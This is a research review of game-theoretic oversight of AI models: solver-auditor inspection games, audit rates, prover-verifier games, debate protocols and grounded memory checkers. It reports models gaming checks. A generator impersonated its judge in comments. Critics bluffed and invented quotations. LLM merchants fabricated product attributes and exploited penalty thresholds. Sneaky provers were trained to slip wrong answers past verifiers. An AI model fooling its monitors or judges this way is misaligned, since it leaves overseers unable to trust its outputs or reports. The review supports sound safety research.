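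*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) studies such cycles in populations of citizens and inspectors who imitate more successful members of their own group. The rates of crime and inspection oscillate around the equilibrium indefinitely in very large populations, but in finite populations chance eventually ends the cycle, and everyone in a group uses the same strategy.

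The size of the penalty then matters again. In the simulations, crime was likely to die out when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from crime. Intermediate penalties carried the greatest risk that everybody would become a criminal. When inspectors were very rare, the outcome depended on how much crime there was at the start. If there was too little to make inspection worthwhile, everybody became a criminal.

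A solver and an auditor are two models trained on rewards, so results about imitation in populations may not apply to them. Those results still illustrate why the models' final behaviour may depend on where training starts and when it stops, neither of which is included in the equilibrium formula.

The principal would prefer an outcome in which the solver is always aligned and the auditor never needs to check. That cannot be an equilibrium, because an unaudited solver gains by misbehaving. But trained models change gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues propose to keep changing the rewards during training. This would keep the pair close to the preferred outcome, even though no fixed rewards would hold it there.

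### Varying the rewards in a coding experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea on the solver and auditor described in the first section, either of which may abstain. Both agents started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 updates of the solver followed by 75 of the auditor.

Before each round, a controller chose one of eight reward profiles. The default profile gives the solver 1 for correct code, −1 for an error that the auditor catches, and 0.1 for abstaining. The other seven change some of the solver's or auditor's rewards. For example, one raises the solver's reward for abstaining to 0.55, and another raises the auditor's reward for catching an error from 1 to 1.7.

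The controller chose among profiles using a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options is best by trying them. After each round, it measured the principal's value on problems outside the training set and updated its estimate for the profile it had just used, giving more weight to recent rounds. It then drew a random score around each profile's estimate, with a wider spread for profiles it had tried less, and chose the profile with the highest score.

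Before training, 61.9% of all samples were incorrect attempts at a solution, which the paper calls hallucinations. After training with changing rewards, the figure was 28.6%, while three baselines with fixed rewards ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. The test used 200 problems with eight samples each, but the researchers trained each version with only one random seed. The confidence intervals therefore cover variation between problems but not between training runs.

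In one baseline, which kept the default profile throughout, the auditor had almost stopped checking midway through training, abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the mechanism in their theory, in which the auditor has too little incentive to inspect once correct solutions become common. But the solver in this run was still wrong in 59.8% of samples at the end, so there were many errors to catch.

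A different possible explanation is how the auditor is rewarded. Under the default profile, the auditor gets no penalty for staying silent about wrong code, a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and a penalty of 2 for an invalid test. An auditor that often writes bad tests can therefore earn a higher reward by staying silent, however many errors there are. The simple game leaves this out because it assumes that every audit of a wrong answer finds the error.

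The rewards also make it harder to compare changing and fixed profiles. The table shows the solver's rewards for abstaining and for a wrong answer that the auditor missed. The values for the changing rewards are averages over the 80 rounds. The last row comes from a separate test in which the researchers trained the solver alone and rewarded it for abstaining.

| Training run | Reward for abstaining | Reward for an uncaught wrong answer | Wrong attempts at the end |
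|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Pair, rewards of 0 or 1 only | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Pair, default profile | 0.1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Pair, changing profiles | 0.17 | 0.02 | 28.6% |
| Solver alone, paid to abstain | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0% |

In the first three runs, an uncaught wrong answer gave the solver the same reward as abstaining. The solver therefore had nothing to lose by guessing unless the auditor caught its errors and the rewards penalised it for them. Errors fell only in the two runs where abstaining earned a higher reward. The changing rewards may therefore have worked mainly because they favoured abstention on average.

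The controller's record supports the same conclusion. It used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, close to an even rotation, and never identified a clearly better one. Its final estimates for them ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Two more baselines would help settle the question, one that rotates the profiles at random and one that fixes the rewards at their average.

Training with two agents did avoid the failure in the last row of the table, where the solver abstained on 97.5% of samples and solved 1.5%. The solver trained with changing rewards tended to skip problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of the problems it would otherwise have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems.

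They also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of that run. Averaged over all auditors, the principal's value rose from 0.049 with the initial solver to 0.242 with the final one. Averaged over all solvers, the value peaked early, rising from 0.043 with the initial auditor to 0.197 with the one from round 22, then falling to 0.173 with the final one. The later gains came mostly from a solver that attempted less and was right more often.

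On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the trained solver produced wrong attempts on 56.75% of 400 tasks, compared with 84.0% for the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer tasks than that pair, and the principal's value was lower than for the untrained model and two of the trained baselines. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a balance between attempting and abstaining that did not suit the new problems.

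The scoring scale may also contribute. It gives 0.5 for a caught error and 0.1 for an abstention, although the paper describes it as rewarding abstention over a wrong attempt. If the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, a wrong answer has a higher expected score than an abstention, so a pair that makes fewer mistakes by abstaining more often can score lower.

### Committing to an audit rate

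A principal can also decide how often to check, instead of leaving that to the auditor. In the first section's leader-follower example, the auditor could commit only to testing everything or nothing. If a principal can commit to a rate and has the harness send 26% of answers to review at random, the solver's best response in the numerical example is to be aligned every time. This raises the principal's value from about 0.07 to 0.66. An auditor trained on its own rewards would not maintain that rate, because each audit of a sound answer lowers its reward by 0.7.

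Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. With a punishment of −3, a review rate of 13% is enough to keep the solver aligned, and the principal's value rises to 0.83. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a general result of this kind for agents that claim a benefit by reporting private information, such as applicants for welfare payments. If the penalty increases, the principal can reduce its audit rates in proportion without changing any agent's expected penalty or behavior.

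One example from Das and colleagues has two kinds of claim, which pay 1 and 2, and a penalty of 4 for falsely making the higher one. If the principal audits higher claims with probability p, a false claim brings 2 − 4p on average, while honesty brings a low claimant 1. Everybody is honest when p is above 25%. At exactly 25%, low claimants are indifferent between lying and honesty, and Das and colleagues assume they settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. The principal's value then drops from nearly 1.875 to 0.25, so it should audit slightly more than 25% of higher claims.

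Auditing a fixed number of claims is riskier than auditing a fixed share, because each additional false claim makes the others less likely to be audited. Suppose there are 100 claimants and the principal can do 25 audits. If half of the claimants make the higher claim, the principal can audit half of those claims, and liars do worse than they would by being honest. If all 100 make it, the principal can audit only a quarter, and liars do just as well as they would by being honest. The same could happen to a software team that tests a fixed number of submissions a day while its coders produce more and more.

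Das and colleagues also show that adjusting audit rates in response to the reports is no better than using fixed rates, as long as penalties grow at most in proportion to payments. Their algorithm computes nearly optimal rates in time proportional to the square of the number of claim types. Their model assumes that an audit always exposes a false report, which is unrealistic when the auditor is a language model looking for bugs.

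Agarwal and colleagues extend their game to cases where the review can be wrong. Suppose an external judge, such as a human or another model, rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and the solver gets a different result from the one it aimed for 10% of the time. The audit rate needed to deter misbehaviour then rises from 25% to 39%.

Noise can also give the auditor a reason to check a solver that is always aligned. In this example, the judge would still condemn 18% of that solver's answers, so a catch reward above about 3.4 makes constant auditing worthwhile for the auditor. The outcome in which the solver is always aligned and the auditor always checks is then stable, but it takes a lot of resources, and half of the judge's condemnations would be mistaken.

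A less expensive option is to combine an auditor with random reviews. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but do not test, a procedure in which the judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the others. The agents don't know in advance which unflagged answers the judge will see. If a review exposes an error that the auditor missed, the designer can penalise both agents, so the auditor risks a penalty whenever it fails to flag an error.

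The random share also limits the damage from an auditor that stops flagging. If the share is 10%, the judge makes no mistakes and the auditor flags nothing, the solver in the original example expects to gain 0.5 and lose 0.2 by misbehaving. A punishment of −5 would raise the expected loss to 0.6, enough to deter it. The harsher punishment works here because the harness fixes the share, so the auditor cannot reduce it.

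### More than one auditor

Adding auditors does not necessarily mean that more answers get checked, because each auditor's incentive depends on what the others do. Suppose two auditors check independently in the numerical example and split the catch reward if both find the same error. The solver is still indifferent when the chance that at least one of them checks is 25%, so each auditor checks only 13% of answers. Sharing the reward also lowers the expected reward for each check, so the auditors need a higher error rate to keep checking, and the solver's probability of being aligned falls from 53% to 51%.

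*A double-edged sword* (2015) studies this kind of free-riding in an evolutionary inspection game that includes ordinary people, who commit no crimes but benefit from enforcement without giving up any of their own payoff to help punish criminals. Criminals, punishers and ordinary people can then all survive in a cycle in which each group outcompetes one of the others. Allowing punishers to differ in how severely they punish solved the free-rider problem more effectively but did not abolish crime.

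Adding auditors also produces more false alarms. If five auditors each flag 10% of sound answers independently, 41% of sound answers will receive at least one flag. Agarwal and colleagues suggest starting a full review only when a minimum number of auditors object. Requiring two objections would reduce the figure to 8%, but only if the auditors judge independently. When they can see one another's objections, one mistaken flag may prompt others, and the threshold then offers little protection. The researchers recommend rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising unnecessary ones, though they acknowledge that it may be hard to tell which complaints were informative.

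*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) uses deposits and reputations for a committee that vets "skills" (add-on packages for language-model agents). Auditors that repeatedly vote wrongly lose both. In the paper's model, the only Nash equilibrium is for the developer to submit a harmless skill and the auditor to vote truthfully. In a 600-round simulation, honest auditors gained deposits and reputation, while malicious ones lost nearly everything.

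This equilibrium is in pure strategies, unlike that of the inspection game, because the auditor chooses between a true and a false vote, not whether to inspect. The simulated auditors also followed fixed patterns, such as voting correctly 80% of the time, so the simulation does not show whether a strategic auditor would save effort by guessing. Such deposits can also make colluding with developers less attractive to auditors.

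### Penalties based on complaints

All of these schemes need someone who can find out whether an answer was wrong. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a 2026 preprint with a 2027 publication date, Yang, Fan and colleagues consider an online marketplace that cannot do this. Language-model agents write product listings for merchants and may invent attributes to win sales. The platform sees only customer complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake. Agents told to be honest still fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added when they faced competition.

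The platform acts as leader in a leader-follower game and commits to a rule that lowers a merchant's reputation, and with it the merchant's sales. If D is the merchant's rate of complaints and r its current reputation, the reduction is

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ, called a deadband, allows for mistaken complaints. With false complaints at 5% and a threshold of 7.5%, an honest merchant is normally not penalised, while one with complaints at 20% is penalised for the 12.5 points above the threshold. The term λr increases the penalty for merchants with a good reputation, because buyers scrutinise them less and are less likely to complain when deceived. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, based on assumptions about how scrutiny declines.

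In the simulations, honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without a threshold. The rule also produced the highest consumer welfare of the policies compared, whichever of the four models played the merchants. It protected consumers partly by moving sales away from dishonest merchants, which works even if those merchants keep lying.

The theory also requires merchants to respond to the penalty by lying less, but the penalty alone barely changed how much they fabricated. The models had frozen weights, so lost sales could affect their behaviour only through the prompt. Yang and colleagues then added an instruction, shown only after a merchant's reputation had fallen, to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When the instruction stayed in memory, fabrication fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma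 3 27B and 62 for Llama 3.3 70B, both open models, and by 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the merchants fabricated freely when lying carried no penalty. A generic note shown at the same moments had no such effect, so the wording mattered. But it may have mattered more than the penalty. When the researchers showed the specific note in every round, merchants became more honest even when lying carried no penalty. The penalty may therefore have mainly determined when the merchants saw an effective instruction.

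The researchers also told merchants to exploit the threshold by lying as much as they could without being penalized. A rational merchant doing this perfectly would mislead about 2% of buyers. The models misjudged the limit and fabricated 47% to 77% of the attributes they added. This lowered their reputation, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, so they did more harm than the theory predicts from a rational cheat.

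## Verifiers trained against honest and dishonest provers

An auditor with a strong incentive to check is of little use if it cannot tell correct work from faulty work that looks correct. A prover-verifier game is a way to train that ability. The prover writes solutions and tries to get them accepted, and the verifier, usually a smaller model, judges whether each one is correct. The verifier checks every solution, so the effort of checking, which is central to the audit game, is not a factor here. Judging the solutions is hard because the prover is more capable than the verifier and may be dishonest.

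With language models, training runs in rounds on problems whose answers the developer already knows. A helpful prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a sneaky prover earns one when the verifier accepts its wrong solutions. In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions from both provers and learns to tell them apart, and the provers then train against the improved verifier. In the software team, a helpful coder would write a date filter that works and is easy to follow, while a sneaky coder would write a tidy one that fails on 29 February.

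### Completeness and soundness

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game with a single prover that always argues for "yes", whatever the truth. The verifier's payoff depends on giving the right answer, so the two players' interests agree when the answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". A good verifier has two properties, which come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science:

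- **Completeness:** if the correct answer is "yes", some prover can always convince the verifier of it.
- **Soundness:** if the correct answer is "no", no prover can convince the verifier that it is "yes".

A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

In one experiment, the players had to look for a plus sign of a particular colour in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. The verifier could process only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The trained prover sent the position of the plus sign if there was one, and otherwise the position of the most similar patch, which the verifier rejected.

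Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted them all. The paper reports these results as precisions of 1.0 and 0.0 respectively, but the figures only make sense as the share of false claims rejected.

### Why the verifier commits first

In the leader-follower version of this game, the order of moves determines whether the prover has a reason to be informative. If the prover moves first, it commits to a way of arguing, and the verifier then works out what each message implies. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If half of all claims are true and the messages carry no information, the verifier assigns 50% to every claim and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If the messages are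 informative enough for the verifier to assign 80% to half of the claims and 20% to the rest, the average loss rises to 0.92. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only claims that come with a proof it can check. The prover's best response is to supply a real proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound arrangements, provided at least one exists.

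The verifier also has to commit to a rule before it sees the problem. Otherwise, "always answer yes" would be a perfect rule for any problem whose answer is yes, and the verifier would never need a proof. If both players choose at the same time, every good arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, but bad equilibria can exist too. For example, if the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores it, neither gains by changing its strategy alone.

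Finding a leader-follower equilibrium for neural networks takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two players in alternation and looked for a Nash equilibrium instead. They then froze the verifier to test whether its rule would still work against a prover that had time to find a best response.

### The legibility tax

OpenAI ran the first experiment with large language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions to be legible, meaning easy for someone else to check. They first trained a model on grade-school maths problems only for correctness. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

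The researchers then trained a prover and a verifier on separate halves of the problems. The helpful and sneaky provers were a single model with two prompts. At the start of each round, the researchers reset both the prover and the verifier to their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds, as they added solutions from the latest provers.

Their theorem uses a stricter form of completeness, in which the helpful prover must also solve every problem correctly. It shows that an equilibrium with the verifier as leader exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The theorem assumes that the prover can produce any solution, that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, the more convincing one earns more.

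The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first rule. It measures the verifier's score relative to the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution with an above-average score earns that score if it fits the prover's role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. A solution below the average gets −1. A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct solution with a below-average score, but only −0.5 for a wrong solution with an above-average score of 0.5. A reward that put correctness first was closer to the theory but led to less stable progress.

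Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. Results were similar for verifiers pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

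The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no human had taken part in the training. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Making solutions legible reduced accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved 80%.

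### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee propose to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's job. The developer trains a solver only to find correct answers, then freezes it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that is easy to check, keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which also receives the correct answer, writes a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. The verifier judges both translations.

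Write τ for the faithful translation and τ′ for the sneaky one. Let v be the verifier's score between 0 and 1, let c be 1 if a translation's answer is correct and 0 if not, and let f be 1 if its answer matches the solver's and 0 if not. On average over all problems, the utilities of the verifier and the translators are

R_V = −½ [ℓ(v(τ), c(τ)) + ℓ(v(τ′), c(τ′))]

R_T = ½ [r(v(τ), f(τ)) + r(v(τ′), 1 − c(τ′))].

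The loss ℓ is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth. The reward r follows the two rules from Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, except that the faithful translator's role is now to match the solver, whether or not the solver is right.

Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier leads, the players are in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold: the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts that translation whenever the answer is correct, and the verifier rejects every possible solution with a wrong answer. The proof shows that if any condition failed, some player would gain by changing strategy. If the faithful translator altered an answer, it could raise its reward by restoring the original. If some wrong solution could earn a positive score, the sneaky translator would submit it, and the verifier would do better with a rule that makes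 no errors.

That last step needs an error-free rule to exist, so the proof assumes that the verifier could be a perfect classifier. But a perfect classifier could judge the answer without a translation. The argument also works for a weaker verifier that accepts only answers with a valid proof, as long as the translator can write such a proof for every correct answer the solver finds. The theorem doesn't show that a small language model can learn even this weaker rule.

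The theorem also allows the solver to be wrong. Both translators then try to get a wrong answer accepted, and the verifier has to reject both. In training, however, when the solver was wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score earned less reward the more convincing it was, so the theorem does not strictly cover the game that the models played.

In the experiment, the solver and the translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

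| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax fell from 34.7 percentage points in the ordinary game to 0.1. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system's accuracy could fall only slightly below the solver's. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee mention this restriction as another possible cause of the tax.

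The experiment did not test legibility on people, and one sample output gives reason to doubt it. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the addition to know which is right, a step the translator had included before training. One example doesn't show that translations generally got worse, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the system avoided the legibility tax or merely produced less legible proofs.

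### Debate before a judge

The verifier in these games sees one solution at a time and has to find any flaw itself. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that job to a second capable agent. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss.

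Counting prime numbers shows how this can help a weak judge. Suppose an agent claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Its opponent disputes this, so the agent has to say how many are in each half of the range. If it correctly says 15 for the lower half, it has to claim 11 for the upper half, which contains only 10. The opponent picks the upper half, the agent splits it again, and after about seven rounds the agent is defending a claim about one number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, finds no remainder, and rules against the agent. Doubling the range would add only one round.

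The argument that honesty wins at equilibrium has four premises:

1. The judge can correctly decide the narrow claim on which the debate ends.
2. A false answer contains a flaw that the opponent can find and demonstrate, while an honest agent can answer any objection to a true one.
3. Each agent gains by defeating the other.
4. Training brings both agents to an equilibrium, where each argues as well as it can against the other.

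If all four premises hold, an agent that lies will lose, so it does best by telling the truth from the start. Because the payoffs are zero-sum, each agent gains by defeating the other. Irving and colleagues call the second premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", their central claim, and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They only hope that training reaches an equilibrium. Unstable training might produce honest agents that forget how to answer a liar and then lose to the next one.

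They also prove a result about a mathematical version of debate, in which the agents have unlimited computing power and the judge is an error-free algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. If both agents play optimally, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge that checks a single agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. Researchers believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

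### When a lie is too hard to refute

The opponent in the prime-counting debate wins because it knows which half of the range contains the error. Real agents have limited computing power and may know that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the flaw. For example, an agent could defend a false conclusion with 100 difficult steps, one of them invalid. If the judge can examine only one step and the opponent has to guess which one is invalid, the false conclusion goes unrefuted 99% of the time.

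*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. The paper notes that such arguments arose spontaneously in earlier experiments, so the second premise can fail in practice.

One reply is to make the honest side's task easier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that under its protocol, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. For example, a coder would have to document how and why every piece of its program works.

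Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol keeps debates short by changing the opponent's task. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a probability it believes is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

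In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being valid. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is has no reason to think any of these estimates is wrong. Together they allow for one invalid step, which is enough to leave the conclusion unsupported, so the argument fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version of soundness in which an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. Completeness also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The 100-step argument would be unstable even if every step were valid, because the conclusion is certain if each step has a probability of 100% but could be false if each has 99%.

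An honest prover therefore has to find an argument with overlapping support, such as a program with many tests, none of which is decisive. If no such argument exists, the protocol rejects a true answer, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

### Training a critic against a weak judge

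*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. A generator solves a maths problem, and a critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model with frozen weights acts as judge and votes eight times. If six votes favour the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, not to set rewards.

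Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

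Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so the generator changed less with each step. This, rather than the critic, may explain part of the difference in how soon accuracy fell.

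The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct ones.

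When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its explanation to under 50 words, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the generator's solution. Letting the generator reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge.

Another test bears on whether the truth is easier to defend. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, based on known answers, improved only slowly. A critic trained to classify the solutions itself learned to do so accurately, so being able to classify solutions accurately was not enough to persuade this judge.

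Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They attribute this less favourable result to an easier set of problems, which the model could mostly solve before training, and to a limit on how long the model could reason.

### Known answers and a judge that is hard to fool

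A prover-verifier game needs known answers throughout training, both to teach the verifier and to determine whether each prover has kept to its role. A developer can therefore train the verifier most easily on problems where it is needed least, and has to hope that its skill carries over to other problems. Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that debate can take its rewards from the judge alone. But checking against known answers showed that the generator's accuracy fell while its reward rose. Without those answers, a developer would find it harder to notice this or to choose a suitable word limit.

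Both designs also depend on a verifier or judge whose errors a dishonest agent cannot predict and exploit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) measured how often Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a wrong answer to a difficult science question when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, argued for it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when the prover knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The paper warns that testing two fixed strategies cannot show how often an adaptive prover would succeed. Training can produce an adaptive prover, as happened with the impersonating generator.

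Adding an opponent does not always help a model judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and tasks, and did not help in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify.

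In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Taking a weighted vote of several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges produced a significant gain.

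People also have exploitable habits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

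The participants saw manipulation from only one side at a time, and the effect might partly cancel out if both sides used it. But a debater in training is rewarded for winning, so a style that wins more often will become more common whether the answer it supports is true or false.

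## Whether a supervisor makes a team more reliable

The verifiers and judges in the last section mostly read an answer and accepted or rejected it. That can work only if the text contains what the checker needs to know. Suppose a coder in the software team adds a note to the shared memory saying that the sales database stores dates with the day before the month. The orchestrator can check whether the note is clear and consistent with earlier messages. But if no agent has looked at the database, the orchestrator can't tell from the note whether it is true.

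### What a checker can learn from text alone

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of checking. Their checker decides which proposed notes enter the team's memory, and it sees only the text that the agents have written. It can follow any rule, including a random one, and can read arbitrarily well. The proof compares two environments in which the agents write the same notes with the same probabilities, but a note that reduces the team's error in one environment increases it in the other.

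The error ranges from 0 to 1. A helpful note lowers the error by a fixed fraction, and a harmful note raises it by the same fraction of its distance from 1. Suppose that fraction is one half and the error starts at 0.4. Accepting a note then lowers the error to 0.2 in the environment where notes are helpful and raises it to 0.7 in the one where they are harmful, so the average error rises from 0.4 to 0.45.

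The checker cannot tell the two environments apart, so it accepts the same notes in both. Any accepted note moves the average error across the environments halfway towards 0.5. An average that starts at 0.4 therefore never falls, and at least one environment must end with an error of 0.4 or more. No strategy gives a lower error in the worse environment than rejecting every note. If the checker accepts every note, the expected error approaches 0.5 in both environments.

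A grounded checker also receives a signal from the environment, such as the result of a database query, so it can accept only the helpful notes. If half of all proposed notes are helpful, its expected error falls by a quarter each round, from 0.4 at the start to about 0.02 after ten rounds.

The theorem concerns the worse of two environments, so reading text could still help on average. If nine databases in ten store the day first, a checker that accepts the coder's note gets an average error of 0.25, and a language model may well have learned how common each format is. The theorem also does not apply when the text contains enough to answer the question, as a fully checkable proof does. A verifier can therefore in principle learn to judge maths solutions from text alone, though it cannot determine from text what an external service will return or whether another programmer has changed the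 repository since the agents last looked.

Accepting every note can stop a team from improving even when most notes are good. Suppose the good notes in each round remove a quarter of the current error and the bad notes add 0.1. The error then settles at 0.4, where the two effects cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that such a floor exists if harmful notes keep adding error at a steady rate. A developer can test this condition on recorded runs.

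### Experiments with grounded checks

Chen and colleagues measured how many harmful and helpful notes each kind of checker let through. They counted a note as harmful if it raised the risk of failing the task, and they evaluated that risk separately from the checker's own score.

| Check on new notes | Harmful notes accepted | Helpful notes accepted | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes written | – | – | 0.65 |
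| No check | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Text only | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| Grounded | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

The text-only checker cut the final risk by a third compared with accepting everything. The grounded checker halved the remaining risk, but it still let through some harmful notes because the score it measured did not perfectly match the true risk.

The versions ranked in the same order in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two agents prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. Each run lasted 200 steps, and each delivery earned 20 points. The grounded checker used a search program to calculate the fewest steps to the next delivery. All versions were allowed the same number of moves and model calls, and the scores are averages over five runs.

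| Kitchen | No memory | No check | Text-only check | Grounded check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 180 | 240 | 280 | 320 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 140 | 180 | 220 | 280 |
| Centre pots | 100 | 160 | 200 | 260 |

Memory with a text-only check added 80 to 100 points, and grounding added another 40 to 60, or two to three deliveries. Scores typically varied by 20 to 60 points between runs, so the size of any one gap is uncertain, but the setups ranked in the same order in all three kitchens. The grounded checker's search program was also never wrong about the distance to the next delivery, an advantage few real teams have.

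Real checks are often noisy, as when a test passes on one run and fails on the next. In another experiment, a checker accepted 28.4% of the proposals that made things worse when it ran a noisy evaluation once, and 6.8% when it ran the evaluation five times. A version that adjusted the number of repetitions did about as well, accepting 7.1%, and used 82 evaluations instead of 225.

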